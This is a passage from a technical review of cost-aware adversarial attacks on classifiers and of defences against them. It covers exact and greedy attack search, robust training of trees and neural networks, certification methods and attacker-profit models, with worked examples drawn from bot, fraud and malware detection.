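Going from 10 to 20 added two successful attacks. Beyond that, the extra queries only produced texts slightly closer to the originals.

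The toolkit by Eykholt and colleagues offers ways to save queries. Its most thorough setting tries every available edit and scores the results. A faster setting ignores the current input and looks up each edit's average effect on a set of training inputs. This could easily mislead the search when an edit is useful mainly because it makes another edit possible. The toolkit can also use a trained model that takes the current input into account.

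Allagan and colleagues measured how much a limit on queries matters for phishing sites. Using exact search, they found that 22% of sites needed more than 2 units to get past a detector made of gradient-boosted trees. Greedy search gave 30% with 50 queries and 23% with 500. The gap of eight percentage points between 30% and 22% was the largest they saw at a budget of 2 units with all 30 features, so greedy search came close to the exact result. The cheapest attacks were short, so greedy search had few chances to make a wrong choice.

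### The Twitter-bot experiments

Kulynych and colleagues' 2018 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful for comparing search methods because the researchers knew the exact minimum cost in each case. They used data on 1,289 Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. Their detector, a logistic regression with 88% accuracy, flagged 41 test accounts as bots, and the attacks started from those accounts.

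The modifications A* found averaged 2.2 changes to evade the detector and 3.9 to reach 75% confidence. A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search but sometimes took longer, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python code.

Their heuristic was the continuous distance to the boundary, which was up to 26 times too low. Such an estimate is valid but gives the search very little guidance. How much it helps depends on its size compared with the price of an edit, and they tested three norms:

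| Norm | Price of one edit | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2.18 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.059 |

The L2 and L-infinity estimates were only a fraction of the cost of one edit, so A* often had to expand every account at one cost before moving on to the next, much as uniform-cost search does. Only the L1 estimate consistently saved time.

Giving the estimate more weight had a far larger effect: with ε = 5, the search ran about a thousand times faster. This setting guaranteed only that an attack would cost at most five times the minimum, but every attack that only had to evade the detector had the minimal cost. A few of the attacks that had to reach 75% confidence cost more than the minimum, by at most 20%. A greedy version of A* did equally well without any guarantee, whereas a search with random estimates returned attacks that cost up to 11 times the minimum.

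However, this experiment was easy for greedy search. Each edit moved one feature to a neighbouring range or switched one app on or off, and no edit required another edit first. The experiment therefore couldn't test cases like the bot account with the two-likes rule.

For the version priced in dollars, Kulynych and colleagues used uniform-cost search and left deriving a heuristic to later work. Basic attacks succeeded on 70% of the 41 accounts (about 29), and attacks with 75% confidence succeeded on 19% (about eight). The average cost was $35.70 for basic attacks and $57.60 for high-confidence ones, but the second figure is rough because it comes from so few accounts, and the two averages cover different sets of accounts. The most expensive basic attack cost $281.60, and the most expensive high-confidence attack cost $218.20. Since reaching a higher confidence can't be cheaper for the same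 account, the $281.60 account must be one that couldn't reach 75%. Attacks rarely succeeded on accounts that the detector had rated as bots with more than about 80% confidence.

The search was exact, but the prices in the graph were lower bounds, so the dollar figures are lower bounds too.

### Hiding which website a user visits

The experiment on encrypted web traffic gives bounds in the other direction. In it, a user adds dummy packets to confuse an observer's classifier, a support vector machine with 97.8% accuracy. No admissible heuristic was available, because distances between the classifier's feature vectors don't give the number of added packets.

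Kulynych and colleagues instead ran a greedy search that used the classifier's confidence as its score, which requires only the ability to query the classifier. They tested it on 577 traffic records averaging 1,750 packets each. The search succeeded on all of them. On average it took 0.8 seconds and added 12 packets, and it added at most 52.

Existing defences inserted up to about 3,000 packets. Most defences succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time, and inserting more packets didn't reliably raise their success rate.

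The results of 12 and 52 packets are upper bounds on the minimal cost. Kulynych and colleagues call them tight, but nobody can tell how close they are without an exact search. They still show that the existing defences add far more packets than are needed to fool this classifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those defences, though. The greedy search had the complete record of a visit and could query the classifier it had to fool, while a user's software has to add packets as the page loads and may not know which classifier the observer uses.

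### The Universal Greedy attack

Kireev and colleagues chose greedy search deliberately. Their attacker has a spending limit and needs any successful input within it, so finding the cheapest one isn't essential. At each step, the Universal Greedy attack picks the edit with the lowest score

−(p(x′) − p(x)) / c(x, x′)

where p is the model's confidence in the class the attacker wants. In other words, it buys the most confidence per dollar, keeps only that candidate and skips any input that exceeds the limit. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead took longer and gave the same success rate, to the nearest percentage point.

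With no spending limit, the attack succeeded on 68.2% of card payments using its own score and 53.5% using one modelled on A*'s. This doesn't show that A* is a worse method, because the tested version used the model's confidence as its estimate of the remaining cost and kept only one candidate, so it had none of A*'s guarantees.

The gradient-based baseline was projected gradient descent adapted to handle categories and prices. Against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, Universal Greedy succeeded more often than this baseline at every spending limit, and its attacks cost less.

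Against TabNet, the greedy attacks cost on average 1.03 times the minimum found by uniform-cost search. Across all three types of model, the mean was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was 1, so at least half of the attacks were optimal. Some outliers cost more than 100 times the minimum, and even a few of these can distort the mean. If 0.8% of attacks cost 100 times the minimum and the rest were optimal, the mean would be about 1.8.

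That is a good result for an attacker, but a defender can't tell from the greedy cost alone which inputs are the outliers. An attack that seems to cost $1,000 might really cost $10. The experiments also favoured greedy search. On card payments, the attacker could change only three features, and Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another, so the attacker never had to make one edit to enable another.

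Many other attacks on tabular data give only upper bounds on the minimum cost. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* classifies 13 of 19 gradient-based attacks as adaptations of methods for images. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the method from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, whose genetic search can't rule out a smaller successful change.

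### Integer programming

An integer program finds the lowest value of a formula subject to linear rules, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The bot account's attack fits this form. Let R, L and V be the numbers of replies, batches of likes and verifications to buy, with V at most 1:

minimise 2R + 3L + 5V

subject to R + L + 5V ≥ 6 and R ≥ 2V

The first rule makes up the six missing points. The second is the precondition, and it ignores the order of the edits, which is safe only because the owner can't remove replies.

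A solver usually begins by allowing fractions. The cheapest solution is then 12/7 replies and 6/7 of a verification, for about $7.71. This is a tighter lower bound than A*'s initial $6 because it includes the precondition. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, a method called branch and bound. The cheapest attack costs $12 without verification and $9 with it. These cases cover every possible attack, so the minimum cost is exactly $9.

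Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, extended integer programming to models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether an account has fewer than three replies, and ends at a leaf with a number. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each question and a variable for each leaf. Three groups of rules tie them together:

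- Answers about the same feature must agree. An account with fewer than three replies also has fewer than six.
- Exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and it must match the answers.
- The active leaves' numbers must add up to the wrong classification.

The cost depends only on the answers. Suppose the trees ask whether the number of replies is under 3 and whether it is under 6, and write p₃ and p₆ for the answers, with 1 for yes. Starting from one reply at $2 each, the cost of buying replies is

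4(1 − p₃) + 6(1 − p₆)

which gives $4 for reaching three replies and $10 for reaching six. Kantchelian and colleagues used norms and weighted counts of changed features, but the same construction works for any modular cost. Chen and colleagues used it to measure the total cost of evading their spam detectors. If the solver reports that the rules can't all hold, no attack exists.

The drawback is that the search can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a certain answer is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work for every model. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble with one tree per condition. Each violated condition subtracts enough to make the total negative, so any input with a positive total solves the puzzle. Their solver could still handle the models they trained, and on handwritten digits, tree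 ensembles were the easiest to fool of all the models they compared. For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues report that one attack can take up to an hour.

A defender who cares about changes up to a particular size can fix that size in advance. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that this turns the search for a minimum into a yes-or-no problem, which is potentially much faster to solve. *FocusBranch* (2026) does this for neural networks that classify images, limiting the number of changed pixels. It splits the problem into cases by which pixels may change, and uses an integer-programming solver on those it can't split further. If the network withstands every allowed change and the solver is reliable, the method will eventually prove it.

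### Bounds that improve while the search runs

When finding the exact size of the smallest successful change would take too long, a defender can still bound it. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) computes lower bounds by merging trees into ever larger groups. Each round of merging tightens the bound but takes much more computation than the last.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, replaced the merging with a search based on A*. Each step picks a leaf from the next tree, rather than one of the attacker's edits, and some input must be able to reach all the leaves picked so far. The search looks for the highest total score that any permitted input can get, so an admissible estimate is now one that is never too low. The estimate adds the values of the leaves already picked to the highest compatible leaf value from each remaining tree.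 If the picked leaves add up to 0.4 and the best compatible leaves in the last two trees are worth 0.3 and −0.2, the total can't exceed 0.5.

If the highest possible score for any input within the budget is below the threshold, no attack within the budget exists. The best estimate in the queue is an upper bound on that score, so the defender can stop the search early if this estimate is below the threshold. Giving the estimate less weight makes the search produce complete inputs sooner, and any that crosses the threshold is a working attack.

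Devos and colleagues describe robustness tests that limit how far each feature can move, but their search also accepts other constraints. One could add a shared budget by discarding any combination of leaves whose lowest-cost input exceeds it. With a modular cost, this minimum cost is easy to calculate because each feature only has to move to the nearest value the leaves allow. Adding another leaf to the combination can never lower the minimum, so the search would not discard an attack that is within the budget. Preconditions and order-dependent costs would still require the transformation graph.

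## Training and certifying models against a cost budget

The searches described so far start from a finished classifier. A defender who knows the attacker's prices can also use them earlier, during training, to make the cheapest attack more expensive. If R_B(x) is the set of inputs within reach of x on a budget of B, the defender chooses the model's parameters θ so as to

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in R_B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

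This objective replaces the norm ball in Mądry and colleagues' objective with the reachable set. The bracketed term, averaged over the data, is again the loss under attack.

Finding the inner maximum makes training slow. The reachable sets don't depend on the classifier, but the worst input in each set can change whenever the parameters do, so the defender has to find it again for every example on every pass through the data. Kireev and colleagues report that their graph search needs thousands of queries to the model and can take seconds per example. At one second per example, a single pass through their card-payment dataset of about 600,000 transactions would take about a week, and neural networks usually need many passes. Exact attacks on large tree ensembles are even less practical because each can take up to an hour.

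Training methods therefore solve an easier problem. Some shortcuts make the simulated attacker too strong, which lowers the model's accuracy, while others make it too weak, so the model never trains against some attacks within budget.

### TREANT and the money already spent

An ordinary decision tree grows from the top. At each leaf, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold, picks the split that most reduces the loss on the examples there, and then repeats this in the two new leaves. An attacker complicates this because they can move some examples across a split.

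TREANT trains decision trees against attackers with rewriting rules and a shared budget. At each candidate split, it sorts the examples into those that always go left, those that always go right and those that the attacker can send either way. For the last group, it counts the larger of the two possible losses. With the usual loss functions, the total is convex in the two leaves' predictions, so a standard solver can find the best pair without trying every combination of attacks.

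Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven examples whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the squared error. A split sends the first three left and the other four right, but the attacker can push the example with value 0 to the right.

| Tree | Left prediction | Right prediction | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Split that allows for the attacker | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
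| The same, with the right leaf split again | −1.5 | 1 or 2 | 3.75 |
| The same, with TREANT's constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 or 2 | 3 |

The third row shows how growing a tree one split at a time can go wrong. The second split puts the example with value 0 in a leaf with one of the 2s and predicts their average, 1. This would help if the attacker still pushed the example to the right, where its loss is now 1, but the attacker can do better by leaving it on the left, where its loss is 2.25. The extra split therefore raises the loss under attack.

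TREANT prevents this with a constraint called attack invariance. Once the algorithm has assumed that the attacker pushes an example to one side, later splits must keep the example's loss on that side at least as high as on the other. In the toy tree, the constraint raises the prediction from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the loss under attack to 3.

To enforce the budget, TREANT tracks the minimum total cost of the attacks needed to bring each example to its current leaf. The total starts at zero. When an attack pushes the example across a split, the algorithm adds the cost of that attack, and at later splits it considers only changes that fit within the remaining budget. In the experiment on census data, for example, adding up to $2,000 to a person's capital gain costs 50 units, and lowering their education level by one costs 20. With a budget of 60, an attacker who has pushed someone across a split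 on capital gain has 10 units left, which is too few to lower that person's education level at a later split.

The running total records the money spent but not the size of the change. If a path tested capital gain twice, the algorithm couldn't determine whether one paid change was enough to cross both thresholds. On any path, TREANT therefore tests a feature at most once if the attacker can change it. This limits what a single tree can learn, but Calzavara and colleagues combine up to 100 trees in a random forest.

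They compared these forests with two older methods. Adversarial boosting adds the most damaging altered examples to the training data in each round, and an earlier robust-tree algorithm considers just four representative attacks at each split. The table gives the AUC under attack for the largest budget on each dataset, with every model trained for that budget:

| Data | Budget | Adversarial boosting | Earlier robust trees | TREANT |
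|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

These experiments date from 2019, but they were unusually thorough because they enumerated every relevant attack instead of relying on a search that might miss the worst one. With the smallest budgets, TREANT had little or no advantage, and adversarial boosting did slightly better on the census and wine data. Calzavara and colleagues report only a slight loss of performance when there is no attack.

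TREANT trains each tree as if the attacker could use the whole budget to fool that tree alone. A real attacker has to fool most of the forest with a single altered input, so the method probably overestimates the threat. Calzavara and colleagues leave for future work a training method that accounts for the other trees in the forest.

### Assigning doubtful points to the worse side

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that would work inside standard software for boosted trees and random forests. They start from the intervals that their cost categories define. If the attacker can raise a feature by up to h or lower it by up to l, the points that can cross a threshold η are those between

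η − h and η + l

Each of these points could end up on either side, so 20 points allow more than a million arrangements. The algorithm avoids trying them all by placing the points one at a time. It tries each point on the left and on the right, then leaves it on the side that gives the split the worse score, so 20 points need only 40 trials. After scoring every candidate split this way, the algorithm chooses the one with the best score.

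In one of their illustrations, a threshold classifies all six points correctly, but two are close enough for an attacker to move across it, leaving four correct. Another threshold misclassifies one point from the start, but an attacker can't move any point across it, so it gets five of the six right with or without an attack.

Because the algorithm decides one point at a time, it can miss the most damaging arrangement and make a split look safer than it is. On four benchmark datasets, it found a more damaging arrangement than the four-attack method at 88% to 99.7% of splits, but a less damaging one at up to 8.6%. It also appears to lack any property like attack invariance. The intervals overstate the possible damage, because they let the attacker make every permitted change at once.

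The main test used their Twitter spam detector and about 423,000 links. For each trained model, Chen and colleagues used integer programming to find the average cost of the cheapest evasion. Moving a negligible-cost feature across its full range costs 1 unit. The table shows some of the results for the weights 1, 2, 4 and infinity:

| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
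| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost-based intervals, widest 0.08 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-based intervals, widest 0.12 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-based intervals, widest 0.32 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Same interval for every feature, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same interval for every feature, 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

The third row shows the headline result, a 10.6-fold rise in the cost of an attack. But accuracy fell by nearly three percentage points, and false alarms on the 71,070 harmless links in the test set rose from about 630 to about 2,900. The second row seems a better trade-off, with a 9.9-fold rise in attack cost and half as many false alarms.

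Training with an interval of 0.10 for every feature raised the attack cost 15.6-fold, more than the 10.6-fold rise above, but caused far too many false alarms for most uses. The better argument for cost-based intervals is that they can give more robustness for the same accuracy. One such model beat the model with a uniform interval of 0.03 on accuracy, false alarms and attack cost under all four sets of weights. But among models with about 94.5% accuracy, a uniform interval of 0.05 gave a higher attack cost than a cost-based one (0.133 against 0.109), although it also caused more false alarms.

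The comparison with ordinary training also doesn't control for model size. The ordinary model had 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while the robust models had 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24, so some of the 10.6-fold rise may come from the larger model.

### Training against a larger, simpler set

Neural networks learn by following gradients, so Kireev and colleagues looked for a version of the inner problem that projected gradient descent (PGD) could handle. Their solution is to replace the set of affordable inputs with a larger set that has no gaps. They do this in two steps:

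- Encode each input x as a vector of numbers φ(x), and define a relaxed cost c̄ between such vectors.
- Allow every vector whose relaxed cost is within the budget, including those that don't correspond to any real input.

The relaxed cost must never exceed the true cost:

c̄(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ c(x, x′)

An attack's relaxed cost never exceeds its true cost, so the set of attacks whose relaxed cost is within the budget contains every attack the attacker can afford. If an attack costs $9 and the budget is $10, its relaxed cost is at most $9, so training can find it. If the relaxed cost were $11, training would leave out an attack that the attacker could carry out. The highest loss over this larger set is at least as high as the true loss under attack, so a model that keeps it low also keeps the true loss low.

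For a category field, the relaxed cost is the price of the cheapest available switch multiplied by half the L1 distance between the one-hot vectors. Suppose a fraudster with a debit card can switch to a prepaid card for $5 or a credit card for $20. Under the relaxed cost, either switch costs $5, and a payment made half by debit card and half by credit card costs $2.50. The model trains against such mixed payments even though nobody can make them.

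The bot account shows how this can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Nobody can get it past the detector for less than $9, but in the larger set the attacker can do so for $6 by ignoring the precondition and buying 1.2 verifications. A defender who trains against an $8 budget will therefore change a detector that was already safe at that budget.

After each gradient step, the method has to bring the altered input back within budget. For changes δᵢ with prices wᵢ per unit, it looks for the nearest point that satisfies

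Σ wᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ B

This region is a weighted L1 ball, and the nearest point in it has a simple form:

δᵢ* = sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0)

The number λ is just large enough to bring the total cost down to the budget. Suppose the budget is $8 and the gradient step adds two replies, one batch of likes and one verification to the bot account, which together cost $12. Then λ is about 0.105, and the projection leaves 1.79 replies, 0.68 batches of likes and 0.47 of a verification. Verification shrinks the most because it has the highest price.

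Raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. Kireev and colleagues prove that the projection never reverses the direction of a change, so the program can use the sign of each δᵢ to select the matching cost.

### Encoding a price that isn't proportional to the change

The projection needs a cost proportional to the change in the encoded feature. If the cost has the form K · |ψ(x) − ψ(x′)|, the defender can achieve this by encoding x as ψ(x). The cost of raising a credit score has this form. Encoding a score x as −log₂(1 − x) turns 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 into 1, 2 and 3, and each step takes one deal.

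Kireev and colleagues give a different example, the exponential cost K · |eˣ − eˣ′|, but they encode x as its logarithm. That is the wrong way round. If z = eˣ, the cost is K · |z − z′|, which is linear as required. If z = ln x, the cost in terms of z is even more curved than before. With K = 1, the two encodings compare as follows:

| Change in x | True cost | Distance between values of eˣ | Distance between values of ln x |
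|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 2 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 3 | 12.70 | 12.70 | 0.41 |

A defender who used the logarithm with the same K would set the cost of the last two changes far too low, which would reduce accuracy. The first row is more dangerous because the relaxed cost is nearly six times the true cost. This breaks the inequality, so training could miss an attack that is within the budget.

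Even with the right encoding, the method doesn't guarantee that the trained model is robust, because PGD can miss the worst point in the larger set, and a low loss on the training data doesn't ensure a low loss on new inputs. In experiments on card payments and home loans, though, attackers generally made a profit only if they spent more than the budget the model had been trained against.

### Deleting every feature the attacker can change

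A much simpler defence is to set every feature that the attacker can change to zero, both in training and in use. No attack on those features can then affect the prediction, whatever the attacker spends. Kireev and colleagues treat this as the baseline that any other defence has to beat on accuracy:

| Data | All features | Without changeable features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
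| Card payments | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Home loans | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

On the Twitter data, deletion lowered performance by only 0.002, so a more elaborate defence could gain almost nothing, and Kireev and colleagues didn't test theirs there. Deletion removed a little over a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing on card payments, and more than two thirds on home loans, where the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features.

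The right choice also depends on the budget. In the card-payment data, changing all three features the attacker controls costs at most $20.30. An attacker with $30 can therefore give them any values, so using them doesn't help a model under attack. Kireev and colleagues found that training against a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that deleting the features was better.

The result for Twitter bots doesn't apply to every bot detector. In Cheon and colleagues' test, a detector limited to features that bots couldn't change was only a little better than guessing. The guarantee also depends on having a complete list of changeable features. If an attacker can alter a feature the defender thought was fixed, the model has no protection against that change.

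### TreeCert's proofs for decision trees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change the classifier's output for a particular input. The complete list of accounts an attacker could reach with $8 was a certificate for the bot account. For larger problems, a defender needs a proof that doesn't require listing every reachable input.

TreeCert, a tool that Calzavara and colleagues built in 2020, certifies a decision tree by analyzing a computer program. It turns the tree into nested if-statements and puts them after the program that represents the attacker. If the combined program can never return the wrong label for an input, that input is safe.

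Running the program on every possible attack would take too long. TreeCert instead uses abstract interpretation, a standard technique for checking software that tracks ranges and relations between variables in place of individual values. Take the earlier example with the input (6, 8), a budget of 10, and rules that lower feature 1 by up to 1 for a price of 5 or raise feature 2 by up to 1 for a price of 4. If the attacker uses the first rule m times and the second n times, the analysis finds that

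- feature 1 ends between 6 − m and 6
- feature 2 ends between 8 and 8 + n
- 5m + 4n ≤ 10

The tree first tests whether feature 2 is at most 10. Raising it above 10 would take three uses of the second rule, for 12 units, so this test always succeeds. It then tests whether feature 1 is at most 5, which the attacker can make true for 5 units. The attacker can therefore cause the wrong label, so TreeCert doesn't certify the input.

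These ranges and relations describe a set that contains every possible attack, but it can also contain inputs that no attack produces. This is called an over-approximation. If TreeCert certifies an input, the input really is safe. If it doesn't, there may be an attack or the analysis may just be too coarse. The tool can therefore overestimate the error rate under attack but never underestimate it. The table compares its estimates with the true rates, which Calzavara and colleagues found by enumeration:

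| Data | Largest budget | Error without attack | True error under attack | TreeCert's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80 | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| House prices | 40 | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 60 | 24% | 38% | 40% |

The bounds are close, and the changes they correspond to are often small. On the wine data, for example, a budget of 60 units allows 12 increases of 0.01 in the alcohol level or 30 reductions of 0.01 in the residual sugar. On the census data, it allows 12 increases of $200 in capital gain or six extra working hours a week.

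Certification doesn't change the tree, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy. TreeCert always finished within an hour. On the census data, enumeration took roughly three times as long with each step up in the budget, and more than 12 hours at a budget of 100. Calzavara and colleagues tested TreeCert only on single trees, but they expect extending it to forests to be straightforward.

### Certificates for files under byte edits

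Neural networks that read whole files need a different approach. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors against an attacker who can insert, delete or replace any byte, at a cost of 1 per edit. The method deletes most of the file at random, classifies what is left, repeats this on the order of a thousand times, and returns the most common classification.

If the attacker has replaced r bytes, and the method deletes each byte with probability p, then all r of them disappear with probability pʳ. In those cases the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attacker can therefore reduce the winning class's share of the vote, μ, by at most 1 − pʳ. With two classes and the ordinary threshold of one half, the answer can't change as long as

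μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ 1/2

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. Random deletions are enough because the proof only requires the original and altered files to look alike after the deletions.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 138 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, because beyond that pʳ is less than one half. The typical file in their first malware dataset came very close to this limit:

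| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

With 99.5% of the bytes removed, the detector receives about 50 bytes of a 10,000-byte file, yet its accuracy falls by only 2.4 percentage points. The loss was much larger on a second dataset, where certifying a median of 68 edits reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

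Restricting the attacker's edits can strengthen the certificate. If the attacker can only insert bytes, the winning class keeps at least μpʳ of the vote after r insertions, where μ is its original share and p is the deletion rate. With 90% of the vote and a deletion rate of 99.5%, the certificate covers 117 insertions, compared with 101 edits of any kind. Defenders can also shift the voting threshold in favor of the malicious label, since attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious. This raised the median certified radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

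The program estimates the vote from a sample, so each certificate has a small, chosen chance of being wrong. The guarantee also covers only small changes, since 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a typical file. When Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, four of the attacks made changes well beyond the certified distance. Four of the six still succeeded less often against the defended model than against the undefended one, but this is experimental evidence and not a proof.

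### Certificates for text

Certifying a text model against even a single edit can be hard. Interval bound propagation, the usual technique for neural networks, puts a range around each input number and tracks the ranges through the network. It can't handle insertions and deletions, because they change the length of the text. It also works poorly for replacements. An attacker who can replace any one character could choose any position, so every position needs a range wide enough for every character. Together, the ranges then cover every possible text of that length, which is too broad to certify anything useful.

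Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid ranges altogether. Levenshtein distance is the edit distance in which each inserted, deleted or replaced character costs 1. Their method, LipsLev, computes a limit G on how much one such edit can change the margin, which is the correct class's score minus another class's score. If the margin is g, the number of edits it certifies against that class is

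g / G, rounded down

For example, a margin of g = 2.5 with G = 1 certifies two edits. The certified number for the text is the smallest over all the other classes. No attack can close the margin with fewer than g/G edits, so this ratio is the kind of lower bound that A* needs for a safe estimate on a nonlinear model.

To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a limit for each layer of the network and multiply these limits together. Levenshtein distance doesn't apply to the sequences of vectors that the inner layers produce, so the researchers use an extension called ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds to this distance according to the vector's length, and replacing one adds to it according to the difference between the two vectors. A product of many limits can easily become too large to be useful. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains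 that the training method therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps the overall limit at 1 or below.

These certificates are certain, unlike those for files, and each needs only one run of the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that verification is at least 10,000 times faster than with existing methods. But the certified edit distances are very small. The model was provably correct for 38.80% of the news articles in AG-News after any one-character edit, and for 13.93% after any two. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be provably correct for 25% at any distance. The method also works only for a particular kind of convolutional network, not for the much larger models that now handle most text.

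### Certificates for graphs and the step from edits to money

Renumbering a graph's nodes changes the data but not the graph, so it should have zero cost. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt et al., 2023) builds this into its definition of robustness. Rotating a molecule should also have zero cost, since it remains the same molecule.

If a graph classifier's answers don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, a proof for one numbering covers them all. Huang and colleagues describe a certificate that uses this property, along with votes over randomly altered inputs, to cover attackers who add or remove edges and node attributes. Graph edit distance is very hard to compute, but a defender doesn't need the exact distance to use such a certificate. If someone has made five edits, the distance is at most five, so a certificate for five edits covers the result.

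The certificates for files and text count edits, while a budget is in money. If every edit costs at least m, a certificate for r edits covers any budget below

(r + 1) · m

For the bot account, no sequence of two edits evades the detector, so a certificate for two edits proves that an attack needs at least three. The cheapest edit costs $2, so the attack must cost at least $6. The true minimum is $9. The certified bound is lower because it treats every edit as costing $2, while verification costs more.

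The conversion is of little use when one low-cost action makes many edits. The Android attackers who transplanted code from harmless apps could add thousands of bytes in a single step, so a certificate for 137 bytes gives almost no information about the cost of that attack. Huang and colleagues' method can count larger units, such as whole machine instructions, but a transplanted block contains many of those too.

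## Attacker profit and errors in the assumed costs

Training or certifying a model against a budget helps only if real attackers spend no more than that. For attackers who want money, the defender can estimate the budget from what a successful attack earns. Kireev and colleagues call these earnings the gain, g, and define the attacker's utility as the gain minus the cost:

u = g(x′) − C(x, x′)

An attacker may also insist on a minimum profit, the margin τ, and go ahead only if u is at least τ. If the edits don't affect the gain, this gives each input its own budget:

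C(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

Suppose the bot account earns its owner $8 if it evades the detector. The $9 attack then loses $1 and isn't worth making. If the account earns $20, the same attack makes a profit of $11. An owner who wants at least $12 of profit from that account has a budget of only $8 and won't make the attack.

The spammer modeled by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 made the same calculation, but every delivered message had the same value. In the data Kireev and colleagues used, the gain differs between inputs. For a fraudulent card payment, it is the amount of the payment, and for a home loan, it is the whole loan, assuming the borrower repays nothing.

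Not every attacker compares cost with gain:

| Attacker | Account that earns $8 | Account that earns $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Spends up to $10 on any account | attacks, loses $1 | attacks, makes $11 |
| Wants any profit | doesn't attack | attacks, makes $11 |
| Wants at least $12 of profit | doesn't attack | doesn't attack |
| Political campaign with $50 per account | attacks | attacks |

A political influence campaign buys accounts to gain influence, so its budget can't be estimated from what an account earns. University of Cambridge researchers suspect that such buyers are behind the rise in messaging account prices before elections. A defender who expects these buyers has to assume a generous fixed budget.

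The cheapest attack isn't always the most profitable. Suppose the owner is unsure of the detector's threshold and estimates that the $9 attack has a 60% chance of success. Adding a third reply raises the cost to $11 and the chance to 90%. If a successful attack earns $20, the expected profit is 0.6 × 20 − 9 = $3 for the first attack and 0.9 × 20 − 11 = $7 for the second.

### Training against the right and the wrong attacker

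Kireev and colleagues trained some models against an attacker with the same budget for every input, which they call cost-bounded training, and others against an attacker with a budget of g − τ, which they call utility-bounded training. They then attacked both kinds of model in both ways, on card payments (the IEEECIS dataset) and home loans (HomeCredit):

| Training | Attacker | Card payments | Home loans |
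|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-bounded | fixed budget | little success within the trained budget | little success within the trained budget |
| Utility-bounded | profit-seeking | success only for attackers who accept a smaller margin than the trained one | similar, but with some gaps |
| Utility-bounded | fixed budget | better than no defence | better than no defence, by more |
| Cost-bounded | profit-seeking | better than no defence, but costly in accuracy | little improvement, and sometimes a higher utility for the attacker |

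The gaps in the second row appeared in models trained with margins below $500,000, which didn't completely stop attackers who wanted more than that. Training with a looser margin of $1 million still cut the success rate of attacks on home loans by 40% without reducing accuracy.

In the last row, profit-seeking attackers had a higher utility after cost-bounded training with a budget of $4,000 than against the undefended model. But utility in these experiments is averaged over successful attacks only, so a higher average doesn't establish that the defence made attackers richer. For example, if two attacks would earn $10,000 and $500,000 and the defence stops the first, the average rises from $255,000 to $500,000 while the attacker's total earnings fall. The $4,000 budget is also missing from the paper's list of training settings.

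The budgets in that comparison also differed widely. The listed budgets for cost-bounded training on home loans stop at $10,000, while an attacker who wants a $300,000 profit from a $600,000 loan can spend the other $300,000. Some of the weakness of cost-bounded training may therefore come from assuming too small a budget rather than from assuming a fixed one.

On card payments, utility-bounded training is nearly all-or-nothing. With a margin of $50, training covers no changes to payments below $50. Above $70.30, the budget exceeds the $20.30 it costs to change everything the attacker controls, so training covers every possible change. This concentrates protection on large payments and lets the model use all its features on small ones.

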